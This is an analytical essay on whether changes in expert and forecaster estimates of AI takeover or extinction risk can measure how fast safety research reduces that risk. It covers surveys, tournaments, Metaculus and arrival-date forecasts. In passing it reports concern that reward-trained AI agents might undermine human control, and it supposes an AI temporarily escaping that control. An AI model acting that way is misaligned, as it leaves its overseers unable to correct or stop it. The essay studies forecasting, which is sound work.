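In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. He meant only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI turns out not even to be trying to. Just over two years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), he put the loss from a failure of alignment at "10% or 20%". Both statements use the same measure, so his estimate may have stayed the same or as much as doubled.

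Christiano's 10% in 2019 was an expected loss of the future's value, while his 22% in 2023 was the probability of an AI takeover. If a takeover has a 22% chance of happening and would destroy half the future's value on average, the expected loss is 11%. Christiano said in 2019 that a world with unaligned AI would probably not be that bad, so his estimate of the risk may have barely changed between the two years.

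*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that charts his 2023 estimates, shows how much a p(doom) figure depends on the outcome chosen. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in that time at 46%. A journalist could fairly have reported any of these three totals as his p(doom).

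Christiano's 2026 figures cover much shorter periods. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures can't be compared directly with his 22% from 2023, because someone whose overall estimate of takeover risk stayed at 22% would still raise the figure for the coming year as powerful AI came closer. If Christiano's overall figure were still 22%, the 15% would mean that about two-thirds of the risk lay in the next three years.

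By mid-November he seemed more worried, describing the risk of takeover as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Some coverage treated this as an estimate of about 10%, including *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). On that reading, his estimate rose from 4% to 10% in under ten weeks, and k would be about −490% a year.

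His remark is consistent with a smaller change, or none. The formula for k uses ratios, and by ratio even 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, since 10 is 2.5 times 4 and 4 is 4 times 1. He had probably become more worried, because he described new evidence from the weeks before. But no one can calculate a rate from a remark that fits both 4% and 10%.

In the November interview, Christiano also came unusually close to giving a transition risk for a particular date. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and put the risk of takeover at significantly more than 10% if they moved at full speed without precautions that would slow them. If a takeover in that year would require superintelligence, dividing the second figure by the first gives a more than 30% chance of takeover given superintelligence within the year. Mowshowitz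 (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the position as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

The most recent earlier figure of this kind is from 2019, when Christiano said the expected loss was more than 10% if AI arrived soon. It is too imprecise to compare with the later figure, because "more than 10%" could mean 30% and "soon" meant a different set of years in 2019.

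### How much the same person's answer varies

In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that he had made up the 10% figure and would give different numbers if asked again. He also thought that his answers varied a lot from day to day compared with the real changes in his views. When he published the 2023 figures, he said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

A move from 66% to 33% halves the estimate, which would take seven years if research reduced the danger by 10% a year. Two estimates that one person gives a few years apart are therefore very weak evidence about a rate of that size, even when both answer exactly the same question.

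Answers can also be too stable. In the same interview, Christiano admitted that he sometimes anchors on his earlier answers. He joked that if an interviewer told him he had once answered 85%, he would say it was really 82%. People whose figures are widely quoted are likely to anchor more strongly, since they would have to explain a new number.

### Other people's figures

Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated in a 2021 report that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10%. The outcome and the end date stayed the same, so this is a cleaner comparison than any of Christiano's. The two estimates give a k of roughly −64% a year or lower.

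He had reached the first figure by multiplying six probabilities:

| Step in the argument | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making something unsafe but attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
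| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first two steps concern whether anyone will build the technology, and the other four concern what happens if they do. Raising the probabilities of the first two to 100% would bring the total to only 9.9%. If Carlsmith still reasoned this way when his total exceeded 10%, he must have become at least a little more pessimistic about the danger itself. The two totals don't show whether he changed his mind mostly about the danger or mostly about when the technology would arrive.

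*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, putting the existential threat at more than 50% in April 2024. More recently he has said 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. At first glance, the two figures suggest that the danger has fallen by more than half.

Yet Hinton has offered both figures as his view of the same danger. The higher one is his own impression, which he reduces to the lower one after allowing for colleagues who think the risk is smaller. Bensinger and colleagues also quote him as saying he would tell governments there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. He has told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

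Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a range of 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. A range this wide could hide a substantial trend. If the risk started at 25% and fell by a tenth each year, it would stay within his range for almost nine years.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10%. Ord stated the cause and the end date clearly, so his estimate would make a good starting point for a series, though a single estimate can't show a rate of change.

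Other researchers gave figures in the autumn of 2026, during a burst of public warnings from people inside AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, although he thought current models posed little danger. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally at Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10% or more. These statements show how worried two well-informed people were that autumn, but showing a trend would require an earlier estimate from each person for the same outcome and the same number of years. Even then, figures given as "above" or "at least" could hide a change, because someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 15% could truthfully say "above 10%" both times.

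### The reasons for changing an estimate

If estimates followed the progress of safety research, people who revised them would probably mention its results. Carlsmith announced his new figure in a one-sentence note, without giving a reason. In September 2026, Christiano cited the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. In November, according to Constantin, he also cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do.

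Three of these four reasons concern what AI can do, and the fourth is a lack of success in safety research. Nobody in this group cited a safety technique that had worked better or worse than expected. Research probably did influence those who downgraded the "Superintelligence" scenario, because safety researchers had worked out and described the other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, but describing those dangers does not remove them.

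Christiano's case shows that estimates can respond to evidence about safety. In 2019 he listed things that would change his mind, including whether AI systems became deceptive, how well simple oversight worked, and how much progress alignment research made. In September 2026 he wrote that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, and that recent incidents suggest such agents really might undermine human control, which he had previously regarded as a theoretical possibility. According to Patel, Christiano now thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

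Researchers learn from evidence of that kind how hard the problem was all along, so their estimates can rise even while research is reducing the risk. Suppose someone in 2019 thinks that launching advanced AI immediately would carry a 10% risk, when the true figure is 30%. Over the next seven years, research reduces the true risk by 5% a year, to 21%, and AI systems misbehave often enough for this person to work out the correct figure. Their estimate has risen from 10% to 21%, so the formula gives a k of about −11% a year, when the correct value is 5%.

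In the 2019 interview, Christiano guessed that really understanding the problem might cut the 10% loss to 5%, and that a thousand people working full time for twenty years might halve the risk. Halving the risk at a steady rate over twenty years would mean a k of about 3.5% a year. He based these guesses on what he thought researchers could do, and no pair of his later estimates would give a k close to 3.5%.

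## Forecasting panels and people asked twice

Unlike ESPAI and the surveys of safety researchers, a panel questions the same people each time. As long as they keep answering, a change in who replied can't explain a change in the average. A panel also makes small changes easier to detect. Someone who was unusually worried the first time will probably be unusually worried the second time, so much of the disagreement between experts cancels out when the two rounds are compared. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this disagreement accounts for about half of all the variation in experts' forecasts about AI.

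The size of the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's two answers. If n people answer in each round and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the change in the mean is

σ × √(2/n) for two new samples

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n) for the same people twice

ESPAI's answers about extinction had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. With 300 people in each round and a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 between each person's two answers, the standard error of the change in the mean would be 1.9 points for new samples and 0.8 for a panel. If the mean started at 9% and fell at a rate k of 10% a year, it would drop by 2.3 points in three years. That is nearly three standard errors for the panel, but little more than one for new samples.

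*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same experts again may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the example of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' expectations since the 1960s. He would like to track beliefs about existential risk in a similar way, though such tracking has barely begun for AI catastrophe.

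### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in discussion with teammates.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers needed another way to reward careful work. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and are scored on how accurately they do so. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

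In one question, participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 12% among the 30 AI experts who answered and 2.13% among 88 superforecasters, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The medians for extinction were proportionally further apart, at 3% and 0.38%.

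Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. Even among the most active participants, few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger and colleagues find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will learn the right answer for a long time.

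In comments under the announcement, some participants offered more mundane explanations. One recalled that experts and superforecasters began talking to each other only after months of work, when people were already putting in less effort. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Losses like these give a panel some of the same problems as a new sample, because the people who stay may differ from those who leave.

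If opinions are this stable, a later change in the same group is less likely to be noise. But people who did not respond to months of argument might not respond to progress in safety research either, so an unchanged estimate would be only weak evidence that k is zero.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, so their records so far give no reason to prefer one group's estimates.

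### Eight weeks between opponents

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, chosen because they disagreed. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, including on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The formula for k would give about 145% a year for the worried group and −120% for the sceptics. The risk can't have both fallen and risen over the same period, and no safety research could have removed a fifth of it in eight weeks.

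Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This may be a good reason to worry less, but it concerns politics, not the results of safety research. So even when the same people answer the same question and their estimates fall, the fall may not measure k.

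The institute also asked participants what would change their minds by 2030. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If many people reason like this, a small shift in a community's estimates could cause further shifts, and the total change could be much larger than the original evidence justified.

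The two groups mainly disagreed about timing. Both thought AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work would probably arrive by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. A sceptic who came to expect those outcomes much sooner could therefore give a far higher estimate of the risk by 2100 without thinking AI any more dangerous.

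### The 2026 panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey it plans to run until 2028. More than 300 AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers take part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used almost the same threshold as the tournament, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. But the institute asked about AI catastrophe only under two assumed scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table compares the medians from the tournament with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

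| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026, experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026, experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts in 2026 were asked for an estimate under each of two scenarios but not for an overall estimate, so the last column should not be read as a fall from 12% to 10%. An expert's overall estimate should usually lie between their answers for the two scenarios, depending on how likely they think each one is. The overall median in 2026 was therefore probably between 2% and 10%. Using the 10% figure would give a k of about 5% a year, while using the slow scenario's 2% would give 50%.

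Even an overall figure would not show a trend, because the respondents were different. The 2022 experts had signed up for months of debate about existential risk, while LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers. In 2022, the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters in the same tournament differed by a factor of almost six, so a difference between two groups is not evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

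Asking people to assume a scenario can also change their answers a great deal. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%. The same people had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI when they assumed nothing about AGI's arrival. The experts' medians for the two questions were 6% and 2%.

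The shorter period matters much less. In 2022, the AI experts gave only a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe before 2030. If none had happened by then and they had learned nothing else, their 12% estimate would fall to about 11.7%.

### What a repeat would show

If the institute asked the same experts the 2026 question again in 2028, and their risk estimates assuming rapid progress fell, that would be better evidence than any trend so far. It would mean that these experts had come to see a world with very capable AI in 2030 as less dangerous, since the fall could not come from new respondents or from a change in how likely people think rapid progress is.

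They might have lowered their estimates for reasons besides research, such as new laws, a more cautious industry, or greater optimism about the world in general. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats. The ninth wave included a question about catastrophes from any cause, which could help detect a general change in mood. Assuming rapid progress, the median estimate for 2100 was 15% for any cause and 10% for AI alone. If the estimates for AI and for all other causes both fell by about a fifth, safety research would be an unlikely explanation.

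Because people round their answers, the median might not show a k of 10%, which would only lower an estimate from 10% to 8.2% in two years. It would be better to calculate ln(p₁/p₂)/n from each person's two answers and average the results, although this doesn't work for anyone who answers zero. Even then, the comparison would not capture any research that panelists already expected when they first answered.

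### What happened when LEAP repeated a question

LEAP has already repeated one question, about the size of AI's impact rather than its danger. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, participants judged where AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

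The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two sets of answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

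More than a quarter of participants changed their answers by more than a full point in nine months, but the experts' average moved by a fifth of a point because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Answers to a question about catastrophe would probably shift in a similar way, and a researcher who followed only a few people could easily mistake their individual changes for a trend.

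The rise is also a reason to keep the scenarios fixed when asking experts again. An expert who now expects AI to have a larger impact will probably give more weight to rapid progress. If the risk is 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk. Estimates of the overall risk might therefore have risen over those nine months even if research had made AI a little safer in each scenario.

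News about capabilities can arrive quickly. In the same wave, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR, which runs the tests, had measured 3.1 hours.

### Before and after a talk

Estimates can also change in too short a time for the danger itself to have changed. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions for another 13 minutes.

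*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the anonymous survey that the audience took before and after the event. The survey used ESPAI's wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They chose among seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

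The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the effect look larger than it was for most people.

AI did not become more dangerous during that hour, yet the mean estimate rose by as much, in proportion, as it would fall in fourteen months if research reduced the danger by 10% a year. A widely read book or a few prominent warnings between two surveys could hide the effect of a year's research, and reassuring publicity could create the appearance of progress.

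This audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in ESPAI to nearly the same question. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, so part of the change could come from answering again.

The effect was much smaller among people who already knew the subject:

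| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so the fall in the average could easily be due to chance. But the overall pattern fits the 2022 tournament, where well-informed people hardly responded to argument. Publicity is therefore likely to be a greater problem for surveys that include many newcomers to the subject, as ESPAI may.

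### A public forecast since 2018

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and revise them at any time, provides a more continuous record. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters estimate how likely AI is to be the cause if a global catastrophe happens by 2100. A catastrophe means that the human population falls by at least 10% within five years. In a companion question by Tamay in the same series, forecasters estimate how likely an AI catastrophe would be to reduce the population by 95% or more. The table gives the site's combined forecasts on several dates, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

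| | AI is the cause, if there is a catastrophe | 95% or more die, if AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 37% | 68% (226) |
| December 2024 | – | 45% (241) |
| January 2025 | 36.9% (380) | – |
| March 2025 | 30% (384) | – |
| October 2025 | – | 26% (299) |
| June 2026 | 25% (468) | 30% (329) |

AI's share fell by about a third between January 2025 and June 2026, which gives a k of 27% a year under the formula. More than half of that fall had happened by March 2025, when the total number of forecasters had grown by only four. The companion forecast fell even faster, from 68% to 45% in about two months, while 15 people joined. Movements like these are hard to connect to anything in safety research. Forecasters can join or leave at any time, and a few active ones may be enough to move the result.

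The answer about AI's share also depends on other dangers. If nuclear war came to seem more likely, AI's share would fall even if AI were just as dangerous as before. The probability of an AI catastrophe is AI's share multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Forecasters on Metaculus put the latter at 30% in October 2024, which implies about an 11% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

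An earlier series did combine the two. It gave more weight to forecasters with good records, and its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubled from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023. The formula gives a k of −55% a year. Over nearly the same period, ESPAI's mean for an extremely bad outcome fell by a third. At most one of these changes can fairly measure what safety research achieved.

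Metaculus forecasters also have little reason to be accurate. The question about AI's share will not close until 2100, when few of them will be alive to see their scores, and a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction will never be rewarded. Their forecasts of AI's share also vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 10% to 66.6% in March 2025.

### Asking language models

Surveying AI systems avoids some of these difficulties, because a researcher can ask hundreds of them the same question in a day and ask again whenever new ones appear. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle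 nine-tenths of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Newer models did not give clearly higher or lower figures. After adjusting for price and other differences, Kauk estimates that the odds rose by 6% for each later year of release, with a confidence interval from an 8% fall to a 22% rise. For a model that answers 10%, that interval corresponds to a k between about −18% and 7%. Even if these answers did follow the danger, they would be consistent with both no progress and a fall of 5% a year.

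There is little reason to think they do follow it. Language models learn from human-written text, including reports of expert surveys, and 18% of the explanations given with the answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If ESPAI's next result were lower and widely reported, later models might give lower figures because they had learned from the reports. Developers' training choices also influence the answers their models give about AI risk. The figure also rises with a model's price, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive, so the average could fall just because companies had released more cheap models.

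## Expected research and earlier arrival dates

Expert estimates would not measure the risk-reduction rate, k, even if the same people carefully answered the same question every year. Forecasters who think ahead already count the safety research they expect, so their estimates need not fall when researchers carry it out. They also change their estimates when they change their minds about when AI will arrive. In the worked example below, research reduces the danger by 5% or 7% a year, but the formula for k gives values from 10% to −12.5%.

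### What a stated probability contains

The transition risk, R(T), depends on the launch date. People who answer a survey question about AI risk don't know that date, so they have to average over the dates they consider possible:

estimate in year t = sum over all T of (chance that AI arrives at T) × R(T)

Both the chances and the values of R(T) are the person's beliefs in year t, and both can change by the next survey.

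Someone in 2020 might think that launching advanced AI that year would carry a 30% risk, and that research will lower this figure by 5% a year. They would put the risk at 18.2% for a launch in 2030, 11.0% for 2040 and 4.1% for 2060. If they think these are the only possible dates and are equally likely, their overall estimate of the risk is 11.1%.

The timing model requires the rate at which the risk falls from one launch date to the next, as judged at a single moment. This person puts the rate at 5% a year and could have said so in 2020, but the survey collects only the average, 11.1%. By 2024 the same person may give 2030 a one in two chance of being the launch date and the other two dates one in four each. Their estimate would then rise to 12.9%, although they have not changed their mind about how dangerous a launch would be on any of the three dates.

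The example assumes, like ESPAI's main question, that AI does arrive eventually.

### Research that the forecaster already expects

The effect of expected research is easiest to see with a single arrival date. If the same person is sure in 2020 that AI will arrive in 2040, their estimate is 11.0%. Over the next four years, researchers make exactly the progress they expected, which reduces the risk of a launch in 2024 from 30% to 24.6%. But the estimate for 2040 already included those four years of research, so it is still 11.0% and the formula for k gives zero.

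A forecaster's estimate should already account for anything they can foresee. Someone who says 10% today and fully expects to say 8% next year should say 8% now. They may think their estimate will change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by probability, must cancel out. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A consistent forecaster's estimate therefore changes only in response to surprises, and its trend shows how the news compared with what they expected.

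The table shows what the same person might say in 2024, having said 11.0% in 2020, after various kinds of news.

| What the person has learned by 2024 | Estimate in 2024 | Apparent k, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | 11.0% | 0% |
| Research cut the risk by 7% a year from 2020 to 2024, but will return to 5% | 10.2% | 2% |
| Research cuts the risk by 7% a year, and will until 2040 | 7.4% | 10% |
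| AI will arrive in 2030 | 18.2% | −12.5% |
| AI will arrive in 2030, and research cuts the risk by 7% a year | 14.9% | −7.5% |
| A launch in 2020 would have carried a 40% risk, not 30% | 14.7% | −7% |
| AI will arrive in 2044 | 9.0% | 5% |

In the second and third rows, research cut the risk by 7% a year between the surveys, but the formula gives 2% in one row and 10% in the other. The 2% figure results when the person sees the faster progress as temporary, because the formula then measures only the difference between 7% and the expected 5%. If the person instead concludes that research will remain this productive, they apply the extra two percentage points to all twenty years up to 2040. The formula then gives 10% because the whole revision appears in the four years between surveys.

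An earlier arrival date can easily outweigh faster progress in safety research. In the fifth row, safety researchers have done better than expected and will keep doing so, but they have ten fewer years to work, so the estimate rises by more than a third.

Only the last row gives the 5% that the person believed all along. In that row, four years have passed and the expected arrival date is four years later, so AI is still twenty years away. The formula works when forecasters push back their expected arrival date by a year for every year that passes and learn nothing new about AI's dangers.

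### A test for consistent forecasters

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right estimate would have been. They measure a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), where p is the person's estimate of its probability. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. For a consistent person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

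One of their examples is a person waiting to see whether two fair coins will both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

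A steady decline in someone's estimate of AI catastrophe looks odd by this standard. If the estimate falls from 10% to 8% in four equal steps, the movement is only 0.0001, while uncertainty falls by 0.0164, over 160 times as much. But the two quantities have to match only on average, and Augenblick and Rabin point out that a single series of very small changes can't show statistically that a person is inconsistent. A consistent forecaster may lower an estimate slightly in most years and, on rare occasions, raise it sharply.

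Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and sees a 2% chance each year of a serious warning sign, such as an AI system temporarily escaping human control, that would raise their estimate to 30%. After a year without one, they should lower the estimate to 9.6%. The formula gives a k of about 4% a year, even though the forecaster would have made the same revision if no one had done any safety research that year.

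A fall from a low starting estimate is especially weak evidence that anything important has happened. A consistent forecaster who starts at 10% can have up to about a 95% chance of reaching 5% at some point, as long as the estimate goes to 100% in the remaining cases. The limit is much stricter for a rise, since the same forecaster has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%.

### What happens when AI fails to arrive

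The martingale argument has one gap. Rises and falls in a consistent forecaster's estimate cancel out across all possible futures, including those in which AI arrives before the next survey. But the next survey takes place only in futures where AI has not yet arrived, and across those futures the estimate can show a predictable trend.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has about a 5% chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited. As before, a launch in 2020 would carry a 30% risk, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year. This forecaster's estimate in 2020 is 15%, compared with 11.0% for someone certain that AI will arrive in 2040. Both expect to wait twenty years on average, but the forecaster's estimate is higher because AI might come early, when the risk is greatest. If AI hasn't arrived by 2024, the most dangerous dates have passed safely and the estimate is 12.3%.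 The formula gives exactly 5% a year, which matches the assumed effect of research.

So a trend in estimates could reveal k if people always expected AI to be about twenty years away. But the dates that researchers give have not moved later each year in this way. The 2016 ESPAI forecast put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away, in 2061. For it to still be 45 years away in 2023, the forecast date would have had to move to 2068, but it moved to 2047 instead.

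### How far arrival dates have moved

ESPAI's organisers asked about the arrival of advanced AI in two ways, with one question about HLMI, which covers every task, and another about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The table gives the years by which Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of each, based on all respondents' combined forecasts.

| Survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour | Years away |
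|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The announcement of the 2024 round by AI Impacts does not give a year for either.

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. A consistent forecaster might have given a 5% risk in 2016 and then moved the arrival date one year earlier. Their 2022 estimate would have been 5.05% if they believed k was 1%, 5.3% if they believed it was 5%, and 5.5% if they believed it was 10%. Most respondents round their answers, so the forecaster would probably have said 5% in each case. The flat ESPAI median in those years therefore fits almost any value of k, including a high one.

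The next interval should have been more informative, because the expected arrival date moved thirteen years earlier in little over a year. If nothing else changed, the same forecaster should have raised an estimate of 5% to 6.5% with k at 2%, to 9.6% with k at 5%, and to 18% with k at 10%. Instead, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

If respondents believed k was 5%, the fall in the mean is even harder to explain, because the earlier date alone should have raised the mean from 14% to about 27%. For the mean to fall to 9%, respondents would have had to decide in fourteen months that a launch on any given date was two-thirds less dangerous than they had thought.

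For a consistent forecaster who learns nothing new about the danger, the right calculation divides by the change in the arrival date, not by the years between surveys:

k ≈ ln(p₁/p₂) / (T₂ − T₁)

With the ESPAI means for 2022 and 2023, the revised formula gives a k of about −3.4% a year, compared with 38% from the original formula. A negative k would mean that waiting makes AI more dangerous. More likely, respondents did learn something about the danger that year, or they gave the risk and the date without connecting the two. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, and the formula fails if the expected date stays the same.

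The forecast dates depend heavily on the question. Full automation of labour sounds like almost the same achievement as HLMI, yet its forecast date is over sixty years later, a gap that Grace and colleagues call surprising. The full automation date also moved in a different direction from the HLMI date, becoming 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. A respondent who had that date in mind, and believed k was 5%, should have cut a risk estimate of 5% to about 1.2% over that period.

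Respondents also gave earlier dates when asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability than when asked for the probability after a given number of years. In 2023, answers to the first version placed a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers to the second placed it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift since 2022, but it doesn't explain the shift, because both rounds combined the two versions, and even 34 years is less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

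*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers, combining the questions on tasks and occupations and using the median respondent instead of the mean. The result was a 50% chance that all work would be automated by 2073. The middle half of respondents put the chance of this happening by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Respondents who disagree this much about timing would average R(T) over very different dates, so their risk estimates would differ widely even if they all agreed on the danger of a launch in any particular year.

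Other forecasts have also moved earlier, as the HLMI dates have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, with central estimates from the markets and models now in the 2030s. The shift continued through 2026. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

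Not every group expects it so soon. In the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did, the expert expected that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, so it was less demanding than HLMI.

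### Forecasters have expected too little

If people regularly expect AI to arrive later than it does, they will tend to move their dates earlier as time passes, and their risk estimates will tend to rise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The overestimates came mostly from leaders of AI companies and were small.

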